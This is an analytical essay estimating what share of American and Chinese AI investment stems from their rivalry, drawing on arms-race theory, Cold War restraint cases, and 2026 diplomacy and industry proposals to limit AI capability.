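Comparing spenders can partly make up for having few years of data. If rivalry with China drives American companies' AI spending, those that sell to the Pentagon or face Chinese competitors should have raised their spending more than similar companies that do neither. American spending can also be compared with spending in countries that have no stake in the rivalry, such as Switzerland. Both comparisons are imperfect, because the largest American companies tend to sell to the Pentagon and face Chinese competitors, and few other countries have companies of that size.

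The most useful evidence would come from a slowdown in one country with a purely local cause. If a shortage of finance forced Chinese companies to cut their spending while demand for AI stayed strong elsewhere, the action-reaction explanation predicts that American investment would eventually ease too, while the commercial explanation predicts little change. A worldwide loss of confidence in AI would be much less useful as evidence, because spending would fall in both countries whatever had driven it up.

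## How much of American and Chinese AI investment each explanation covers

Few researchers have compared the causes of the AI competition between the United States and China. Shkurti Özdemir makes the fullest attempt, applying Barry Buzan's three models to military AI in both countries. She finds that external threats and internal motives both drive the competition, and names the technological imperative as the main force. She calls it an "arms competition", in which each country modernizes to avoid falling behind, rather than an arms race, Buzan's term for a more intense rivalry that could lead to war.

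She read national strategies and official documents, compared the two countries' data, computing power, talent and investment, and judged how well each model fitted. She also added private companies to Buzan's framework, which she thought neglected them. A qualitative study like this can show that a cause contributed to investment, but not how many dollars it accounts for.

Her verdict also depends partly on how she set up the comparison. Following Buzan, she treats technological change as the setting in which the other two models operate, much as the absence of a world government is the setting for international politics. A setting that affects every decision tends to look more important than a cause that affects only some. A government that fears falling behind usually has a particular rival in mind, so some of what she attributes to technology could equally count as action and reaction.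 Kot, who studied the same competition, traced it to suspicion between the two governments. A reviewer of Shkurti Özdemir's book in *Insight Turkey* thought she should have said more about the limits of Cold War models, since so much AI belongs to civilian infrastructure and markets.

Inkstick's *Why the US and China are Leading the AI Race* describes a different conclusion, reached by Amâncio Jorge de Oliveira, Janina Onuki and Rodrigo Pedrosa Lyra, three researchers at Brazilian universities. In their analysis, government investment and military integration were the decisive conditions for leadership in AI. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which codes each case as having or lacking certain conditions and then looks for the conditions that go with an outcome. They coded the United States and China on regulation, government investment, private sector dynamism, military integration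 and dependence on foreign chips.

Two cases are far too few to test five yes-or-no conditions, which can combine in 32 ways. The researchers observed at most two of those combinations. Both countries are also leaders in AI, so any feature they share, such as a large population or nuclear weapons, would pass the test. Learning whether government investment makes a country a leader would require studying countries that invested heavily and still fell behind. The researchers acknowledge that future work should include the European Union, Japan and India. Even a larger study of this kind would explain who leads in AI but not why governments decided to invest in it.

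### Sorting the money

Neither study gives proportions, but a rough estimate is possible. It divides each country's annual AI investment into private spending (P), civilian government spending (C) and military spending (M), and gives each part its own rival-dependent share (p, c and m). The share for the whole country is then

(P × p + C × c + M × m) / (P + C + M)

On private spending, the investment firm Capital Group expects major American technology companies to make capital expenditures of $791 billion in 2026 and Chinese ones $118 billion, according to Lee's *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (2026). The Chinese figure is less certain. In late 2025, Goldman Sachs (2025) expected the top Chinese internet companies to invest a little over $70 billion in 2026, while Rhodium Group now expects 13 listed companies to invest $139 billion. That total excludes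 ByteDance, which is not listed and whose budget alone could be anywhere from about $30 billion to the $70 billion that Bloomberg reported, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* (2026).

American civilian spending is small, but hard to measure precisely because the main counts cover different things. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026) adds up the research budgets that federal agencies report. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses records of individual grants and contracts. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, searched for new contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description.

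| Count | Period | Total | Outside the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research budgets (National Science and Technology Council) | Fiscal 2025, estimated | $4.19 billion | $3.34 billion |
| AI research budgets (National Science and Technology Council) | Fiscal 2026, requested | $2.82 billion | $2.19 billion |
| AI-related grants and contracts (Stanford HAI) | 2024 | $5.86 billion | About $5.1 billion |
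| Money committed under new AI contracts (Denford and colleagues) | September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | Probably very little |

The first two counts differ even for the same year, 2024, with research budgets outside the Pentagon totaling $3.1 billion and Stanford's count totaling $5.1 billion. One likely reason is that agencies report only the AI part of a broader program, while Stanford counts the full amount committed to any award that includes AI work. The contracts that Denford and colleagues found could be worth up to $91.8 billion over many years, but the government had committed less than a twelfth of that, which works out to under $3 billion a year. The estimate below uses $5 billion for American civilian spending.

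Bank of America's figure for Chinese government spending on AI in 2025 is up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion). Lee reports that Chinese authorities have also been considering a plan to put about 2 trillion yuan into data centers over five years. If that were all new money, it would add another 400 billion yuan a year.

The American military figure, the Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request of $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, is a high estimate of military AI investment. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) lists $9.4 billion for aerial drones, $1.7 billion for vessels and $734 million for underwater systems, which leaves less than $1.6 billion for everything else, including software.

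No reliable figure exists for Chinese military spending on AI. AI and autonomy made up 1.3 percent of the Pentagon's budget request. If the Chinese military spends between $300 billion and $450 billion in all and devotes the same share to AI and autonomy, it spends about $4 billion to $6 billion on them. The estimate uses $5 billion, which is a guess.

### A low and a high case

Most American private investment in AI would have happened without the rivalry with China, since companies had customers, lenders and domestic competitors to think about. In the low case, 2 percent of that investment depended on the rivalry, through a little state help. The high case of 10 percent also includes money from some investors who backed American laboratories partly because they expected China to catch up.

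Much of the US government's civilian AI research has little to do with any foreign country. The National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, accounted for 38 percent of AI research outside the Pentagon in fiscal 2025. The White House also proposed cutting civilian AI research by about a third in fiscal 2026, in a budget that described AI research as a way to achieve "global dominance". The National Science and Technology Council partly explains the drop by noting that actual spending in priority areas tends to exceed the request. But the government would be unlikely to have proposed such a large cut if it saw this research mainly as a response to China.

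Some civilian programs are more closely tied to the rivalry. For fiscal 2027 the White House wanted to cut the National Science Foundation by 55 percent while protecting AI at the Department of Energy, according to R&D World. The department is also part of the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in government science, which the White House presented as a way to promote American dominance. The program had no defined budget when officials announced it, Scientific American reports. A range of 10 to 50 percent covers this mixture.

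The Pentagon's planners think about China more than about any other country, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's statement on the 2027 defense bill also names Russia, Iran and North Korea. Recent wars also created demand for drones, but other conflicts can reduce spending on AI. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, explains that the armed forces buy most AI software for commanders from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, and that the war with Iran had drained those accounts. He works for a company that sells such software and wants Congress to fund it separately. A range of 30 to 70 percent seems reasonable for American military AI.

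In China, the low case for private companies is zero. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from a Bank of Finland research institute, reports that total Chinese investment fell in the first seven months of 2026 while investment in information services and chips rose sharply. It attributes the rise mainly to large online commerce companies building data centers, which suggests a commercial motive. The true share could be negative, because companies might have spent more if they could have bought Nvidia's chips freely. The high case of 20 percent allows for official encouragement and the extra cost of using Chinese chips.

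Chinese government spending on AI depends more on competition with the United States. Caixin Global's commentary *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) argues that China urgently needs to catch up in AI capital expenditure. It says the state and its banks should pay for computing centers because China's stock market investors are less excited than America's, and that some redundant projects would be acceptable. Officials who think this way would spend less if there were nobody to catch up with, but local competition and Beijing's domestic aims would still support much of the building. The estimated share of spending that depends on the United States is therefore 20 to 50 percent.

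Rivalry with the United States explains 50 to 80 percent of the Chinese military's AI investment. Many of the military's published requests concern American ships and satellites, but others concern surveillance at home, and China would probably modernize its forces to some extent without the rivalry.

| Part | Amount ($ billion) | Low share | High share | Low amount ($ billion) | High amount ($ billion) |
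|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US private | 790 | 2% | 10% | 15.8 | 79.0 |
| US civilian government | 5 | 10% | 50% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| US military | 13 | 30% | 70% | 3.9 | 9.1 |
| **US total** | **808** | **2.5%** | **11.2%** | **20.2** | **90.6** |
| China private | 120 | 0% | 20% | 0.0 | 24.0 |
| China civilian government | 56 | 20% | 50% | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| China military | 5 | 50% | 80% | 2.5 | 4.0 |
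| **China total** | **181** | **7.6%** | **30.9%** | **13.7** | **56.0** |

On these assumptions, rivalry with China accounts for 2.5 to 11 percent of American AI investment, and rivalry with the United States accounts for 8 to 31 percent of Chinese AI investment. The percentages in the middle columns are judgments, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

The American total depends far more on the share assumed for private companies than on any other assumption. Raising that share from 2 to 10 percent adds $63 billion, about nine-tenths of the difference between the American low and high cases. Raising the military share from 30 to 70 percent adds only about $5 billion. If a fifth of private spending depended on China, the American total would reach 21 percent. In China the private share also matters most, but by a smaller margin. Moving it from its low to its high case adds $24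 billion, compared with $17 billion for the government share.

A much larger American military program would change the result only slightly. With the full $58.5 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI and networks in fiscal 2027, and private spending at its 2026 level, the high case for the United States would rise from 11 to 14 percent. The main part of that request also covered logistics, DefenseScoop reports, and the year's plans included secure, government-owned data centers and supercomputers, according to ExecutiveGov. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* provides only $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, including an additional $3 billion for the Pentagon's new drone office.

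### Missing money and money counted twice

The American and Chinese government figures are not comparable. Bank of America's figure for China is a broad estimate of government-led investment, while the American figure mainly covers research grants and omits federal chip subsidies and state tax breaks. If those subsidies and tax breaks came to $20 billion a year and four-fifths of the money depended on China, the American high case would be about 13 percent.

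Double counting is a bigger problem in China, where the state owns many of the companies that invest. The estimates for 2025 show how it can happen.

| Estimate for 2025 | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Technology companies and the three big telecommunications operators (Renmin University researchers) | 490 |
| Internet companies alone (UBS Securities) | About 400 |
| Government-led AI investment (Bank of America) | Up to 400 |
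| All AI capital expenditure (Bank of America) | Up to 700 |

The Renmin figure comes from China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025), the UBS figure from Liu's *China's Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely* (2025), and Bank of America's total from The Daily Star's *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* (2025). Adding the Renmin figure to the government one gives 890 billion yuan, 190 billion more than Bank of America's total. The state owns the telecommunications operators, so the Renmin and government figures could easily both include their data centers. Different definitions probably explain some of the gap. If all 190 billion yuan ($27 billion) were double counted and had to be subtracted from the government row in the estimate, the Chinese range would fall from 8–31 percent to 5–28 percent.

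In the United States, the main risk of double counting is that AI laboratories use the money invested in them to buy computing from data centers whose cost is already counted. The estimate leaves out investment in AI laboratories for both countries. The UBS analyst whom Liu cites saw no sign in China of such "circular financing", in which a company funds its own customers. The Pentagon also rents computing from companies that have already counted the servers as capital expenditure. This overlap cannot matter much, because all the American government spending in the estimate is only $18 billion, or 2 percent of the total.

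### Why the shares do not add up to 100 percent

Even if rivalry explains a tenth of American investment, domestic causes do not necessarily explain the other nine-tenths, because a dollar can have more than one cause. Suppose a government creates a $10 billion program because of a rival, and contractors and local politicians then persuade it to spend $20 billion. The program would not exist without the rival and would be half the size without the lobbying. Another $20 billion program might have two groups of supporters, one worried about the rival and the other interested in jobs, either of which could have won approval for the full amount alone.

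| Program | Actual spending | Without the rival | Without the domestic interests | Share that depends on the rival | Share that depends on domestic interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival prompts it, lobbying doubles it | $20 billion | $0 | $10 billion | 100% | 50% |
| Either cause is enough | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion | 0% | 0% |

Both causes were present in each program, but their shares add up to 150 percent in one and zero in the other. The American chip subsidies of 2022 resemble the program that lobbying enlarged. Fear of depending on Taiwan, which China might attack, helped win votes for the subsidies, while companies and states lobbied over who would get the money. AI's place in Chinese industrial policy is closer to the other program, because productivity and an aging population would probably have been reason enough on their own.

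The Shapley value makes the shares add up by introducing the causes in every possible order and averaging what each one adds. In the lobbying example, the rival adds $10 billion if it comes first and $20 billion if it comes after the lobbyists, who can achieve nothing without it, so its average is $15 billion. The lobbyists add nothing if they come first and $10 billion if they come second, an average of $5 billion. The two averages sum to $20 billion, but neither shows how much the program would lose if the rivalry ended, which is all $20 billion. The rival-dependent share is the right measure for that question, even though some of the same money also depends on other causes.

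By the same measure, commercial motives explain far more of the investment than rivalry does. Private companies account for 98 percent of the American total and about two-thirds of the Chinese one, and they would have built very little without the prospect of profit. Technology explains the most, because nobody would have spent this money if AI had not worked, and in that sense Özdemir is right to put it first. But AI works equally well everywhere, so technology alone cannot explain why the United States spends more than four times as much as China.

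### Total investment, military AI and policy

The answer also depends on what one counts.

| What one counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| All AI investment | 2.5–11% | 8–31% |
| All government AI spending | 24–64% | 22–52% |
| Military AI alone | 30–70% | 50–80% |

The two governments look fairly similar when private companies are left out. China's investment as a whole seems more dependent on the rivalry largely because the Chinese government supplies about a third of it, while the U.S. government supplies 2 percent of American investment. People who call AI investment an arms race and people who call it a commercial boom may therefore agree about the facts, if the first group is thinking of weapons programs and the second of data centers.

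Policy decisions are harder to fit into such a table, since many of them cost the government almost nothing. American export controls are almost entirely rival-dependent, because Washington would have had little reason to stop Nvidia from selling chips to Chinese companies if it had not seen China as a threat. A July 2025 order to promote exports of American AI systems, summarized by Stanford HAI, was meant partly to make other countries less reliant on technology from America's adversaries. But it also helped American companies find customers, which governments try to do even when they have no rival. An April 2025 order on teaching AI in schools had mostly domestic purposes, although it too could help the country compete.

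Subsidies and permits fall between these. In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to speed up construction of AI data centers on federal land to keep the United States in the lead. Companies already wanted to build, and the order gave them sites and faster approval. Suppose it lets a company finish a $10 billion data center in 2026 instead of 2028. If the government issued the order only because of China, the whole $10 billion is rival-dependent in an estimate for 2026. In an estimate for 2026 through 2028, none of it is, because the company would have built the data center by 2028 anyway.

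## What domestic causes mean for restraint and agreements

Barry Buzan used the domestic-structure model to warn that a government cutting its own forces in the hope that its rival will follow is likely to be disappointed if the rival's buildup comes mainly from domestic pressures. The rival's factories still need orders, and its officers still have budgets to defend. The cut can affect only the part of the buildup that was a reaction to the other government's forces.

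### Why a partial response looks like none

Suppose a rival's military budget grows by $10 billion a year for internal reasons, and the rival matches a fifth of any cut the other state makes. The yearly change in its budget is then

ΔR = g − k × cut

where g is the internal growth and k is the share of the cut that the rival matches. If the other state cuts $20 billion, the rival's budget changes by 10 − 0.2 × 20 = $6 billion. It is still growing, so many people will conclude that restraint achieved nothing, although the rival would have added $4 billion more without it. Stopping the growth altogether would take a cut of $50 billion.

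| Rival | Internal growth ($ billion) | Share of a cut it matches | Change after a $20 billion cut ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms mainly for internal reasons | +10 | 0.2 | +6 |
| Arms mainly in reaction | +2 | 0.8 | −14 |
| Is running out of money | −10 | 0.2 | −14 |

Apparent successes can mislead too. The reactive rival and the poor one both cut their budgets by $14 billion, but the poor one would have cut $10 billion anyway, and an outsider who sees only the cuts can't tell the two rivals apart.

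The same arithmetic applies to a buildup. If the state adds $20 billion, the internally driven rival adds $14 billion instead of $10 billion, so most of the rival's increase would have happened anyway. Domestic causes therefore reduce both the risk that a buildup will provoke the rival and the chance that restraint will spread.

Whether the cut is still worth making depends on what the state gives up. After three yearly cuts of $20 billion, its budget is $60 billion lower and the rival's is $18 billion higher. That is a serious loss if the money bought useful weapons, but not if it mainly kept a production line open.

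### Cuts worth making anyway

Glaser is more hopeful. He considers suboptimal arming harmful, so in his view a government gains by correcting it whatever its rival does, and gains more if the rival reciprocates.

President Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons in 1969 comes close to this. In the review behind the decision, his science advisers found that germ weapons acted slowly, worked unreliably and had little use on the battlefield, according to *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The decision helped produce a 1972 treaty banning the weapons, and the United States lost little even though the Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty.

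Some AI spending may be equally easy to give up. Beijing could stop local governments from building computing centers that few customers want, and American states could end tax breaks that only move data centers across state lines. Neither country would need to negotiate with the other first. The difficulty is domestic, because the people who gain from such spending will call it essential. McNamara reportedly asked for about twice as many missiles as he thought necessary because he worried about Congress.

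### The record of American restraint

Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) go further than Buzan. *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, uses declassified documents and interviews with former officials to examine American nuclear policy from the late 1960s onward. They found virtually no evidence that American restraint led others to restrain themselves.

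Their main example is missile defense. Defense Secretary McNamara expected the Soviet Union to answer American defenses with more missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was supposed to remove that incentive. Instead, the Soviet Union accelerated its buildup of offensive missiles. A CIA analysis in 1973 suggested that Moscow had signed to limit competition in a field where the Americans were ahead. The treaty may also have freed money for missiles. In the United States, the Carter administration planned 200 large MX missiles in the late 1970s, but in the 1980s the government cut the plan to 100 and deployed only 50.

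Trachtenberg and colleagues also cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon, which found that the Soviet Union responded to American advances in technology, but that the number of weapons it built came mainly from its defense industry's need for continuous production. This is Buzan's inference applied to a real case. Colin Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, also attributes Soviet programs largely to inertia and bureaucratic politics. But he thought that major shifts in the American defense budget eventually affected the Soviet one, while individual American weapons rarely did. If so, canceling one missile would have achieved little, though a large general cut might have worked slowly.

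The historical cases are less clear than they first appear. The United States gave up most missile defense in 1972 while it was putting several warheads on each of hundreds of missiles, so Soviet planners still saw a country building up its arsenal. Trachtenberg and colleagues also point to Britain, which reduced its battleship program in 1906 and again in 1907 while Germany increased its own. But this is a poor test of restraint, because Britain was building fewer ships of a much better type. The *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, made every older German battleship less valuable.

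The former officials Trachtenberg and colleagues interviewed knew the programs well, but many had helped run them and had reason to defend them. Trachtenberg and colleagues accept that the two countries influenced each other. Their strongest objection is to the claim that the United States led the race, which can be wrong even if Moscow sometimes matched an American cut.

### When the rival did respond

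People who favor reciprocal restraint most often cite 1963 and 1991. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did too. According to Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, the Soviet Union also paused its tests, and negotiators completed a treaty against testing above ground within about six weeks. Over the next few months, both governments announced cuts in military spending and in the production of warhead material. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

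Kennedy's approach resembled a method that the psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed. A state takes a step large enough for its rival to notice but too small to endanger its own security, and invites a response without demanding a particular one. The next step can be larger if the rival responds; otherwise the state keeps taking small steps, because a suspicious rival may need to see several before it believes the state is sincere. The method suits a state whose rival matches only a fifth of each cut, since the state gives up little with each step. The exchange of 1963 worked for measures that threatened few important programs, but both countries kept testing nuclear weapons underground, and the Soviet Union built hundreds of long-range missiles later in the decade.

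In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove other nuclear weapons from its ships and cancel several new missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet measures eight days later. Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* reports that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. Gorbachev's response is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody ever matched American restraint.

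Domestic conditions in both countries favored these cuts. Bidgood and Revill report that Bush was looking for savings because of a large budget deficit and was ready to act without a Soviet response. The US Navy already wanted to get rid of some of the weapons. The Soviet economy was collapsing, and an official in Moscow estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save 11 billion roubles. Both countries had also largely finished their latest round of modernization. The Soviet Union therefore partly fits the table's case of a rival that is running out of money. Even then, the defense minister, a former air force officer, blocked a proposal to scrap the country's nuclear bombers.

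Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, but the United States did not follow. It carried out more than 20 tests during the 19 months the halt lasted. The Reagan administration was modernizing its own nuclear arsenal, doubted that it could verify the halt and suspected that it was propaganda. Reagan argued that the Soviets had finished their tests and that joining the halt would leave the United States unable "to catch up". Gorbachev's halt may still have helped to revive talks about testing.

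Bidgood and Revill conclude that a rival is more likely to respond to one-sided restraint when both countries are at a similar stage of modernization and the first step requires a sacrifice and is hard to reverse. By that standard, conditions in 2026 are poor for one-sided restraint in AI. The United States and China are both building quickly, and China, which is behind in computing power, has the same reason Reagan had to distrust a halt.

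### The talks between Trump and Xi

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes a more modest result, in which the two governments would continue a dialogue on AI and discuss a way to notify each other of incidents, but signed nothing binding. Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is".

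The dialogue could affect the spending that each country undertakes in reaction to the other by correcting mistakes about what the other is doing. In 1908 an accurate explanation of the Danzig shipyard's early contract might have calmed the British Admiralty. But a notice that an AI system has malfunctioned contains no information about military programs, so an incident channel would do more to prevent a crisis than to lower a budget. It also would not affect the competition between companies, the needs of drone factories or the ambitions of Chinese mayors.

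Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how this would work.

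An understanding about human control concerns how armed forces use AI, not how much they buy. It could reduce demand for weapons that choose targets on their own, and perhaps each side's fear that the other will field them first. But the Pentagon could still order just as many drones and put an officer in charge of them. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

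BigGo Finance adds that the United States tightened its limits on AI chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting. Judging by what followed the 2022 controls, the tighter limits will probably raise Chinese spending on domestic chips, and they may well affect budgets more than the guardrails do. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that the two leaders also disagreed about global AI rules at the time of the November talks.

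Even an agreement that ended the rivalry completely would have a limited effect on total investment. The rough estimate of how much investment depends on the rivalry implies that, without it, American AI investment in 2026 would have been about $717 billion to $788 billion instead of $808 billion. Chinese investment would have been $125 billion to $167 billion instead of $181 billion. An agreement could have a far greater effect on military programs, where the rivalry accounts for a larger share of a much smaller sum.

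### OpenAI's proposed limits

A proposal from OpenAI is aimed more directly at the main cause of American spending. On November 30, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would agree on the limits and would need adequate safeguards before each increase in capability (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

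The week before, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing such limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026)). Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, the score in the scaling laws:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a loss of 2.0 has a perplexity of about 7.4. Under the 2020 scaling law, ten times as much computing power would reduce the loss to about 1.78 and the perplexity to about 5.9. If the laboratories agreed not to go below a perplexity of 5.9 without new safeguards, a company at that limit would have no reason to pay for a training run meant only to lower perplexity.

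Such a limit would affect technological momentum and the fear of falling behind that makes companies overbuild. Companies would still spend on data centers to serve existing customers, and more people might use AI even if models stopped improving. Military orders and local investment in China would also continue.

Perplexity would be an imperfect basis for a limit, because predicting text well is only part of what makes a model capable. A laboratory might keep a model's perplexity above the limit while making the model more useful, for example by spending more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a score. Companies would then shift their computing budgets without necessarily reducing them. Arms control has had this problem before. Ronald Lehman, a former American arms control official, told Trachtenberg and colleagues that limits on long-range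 missiles had helped encourage the Soviet Union to build the SS-20, whose shorter range put it outside the agreements.

Chinese laboratories are the other difficulty, because American companies that stopped at a ceiling would worry about competitors that had not accepted it. Altman and Brockman acknowledge that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. Unlike Gorbachev's halt, a ceiling would let a country that is behind keep advancing up to that level. This could make a ceiling easier for Beijing to accept and harder for Washington, which has said it wants to keep its lead.

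### The antitrust suit

An agreement among American companies to slow AI may also be illegal. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They claimed that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

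The subscribers' concern has some economic basis. The two overbuilding companies in the earlier example would both earn more if they agreed to hold back. An agreement to hold back for safety would therefore look much like one made for profit, and either could leave customers with a slower or less capable service.

The suit helps preserve commercial rivalry. If companies fear that a court will treat coordination as a conspiracy, each has to decide alone how much to build, and the pressure to overbuild remains. The suit doesn't affect government budgets, and a company can still slow down by itself if its investors allow it. Guidance from regulators might make it legally safe for companies to share test results or agree on safeguards, but probably not to agree on how many data centers to build.

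Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by setting the limits itself, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Towns can also vote against data centers without the companies' agreement. A federal limit would bind every laboratory in the United States, but it would strengthen the companies' argument that China was free to overtake them, unless Beijing adopted a similar limit and Washington could verify it.
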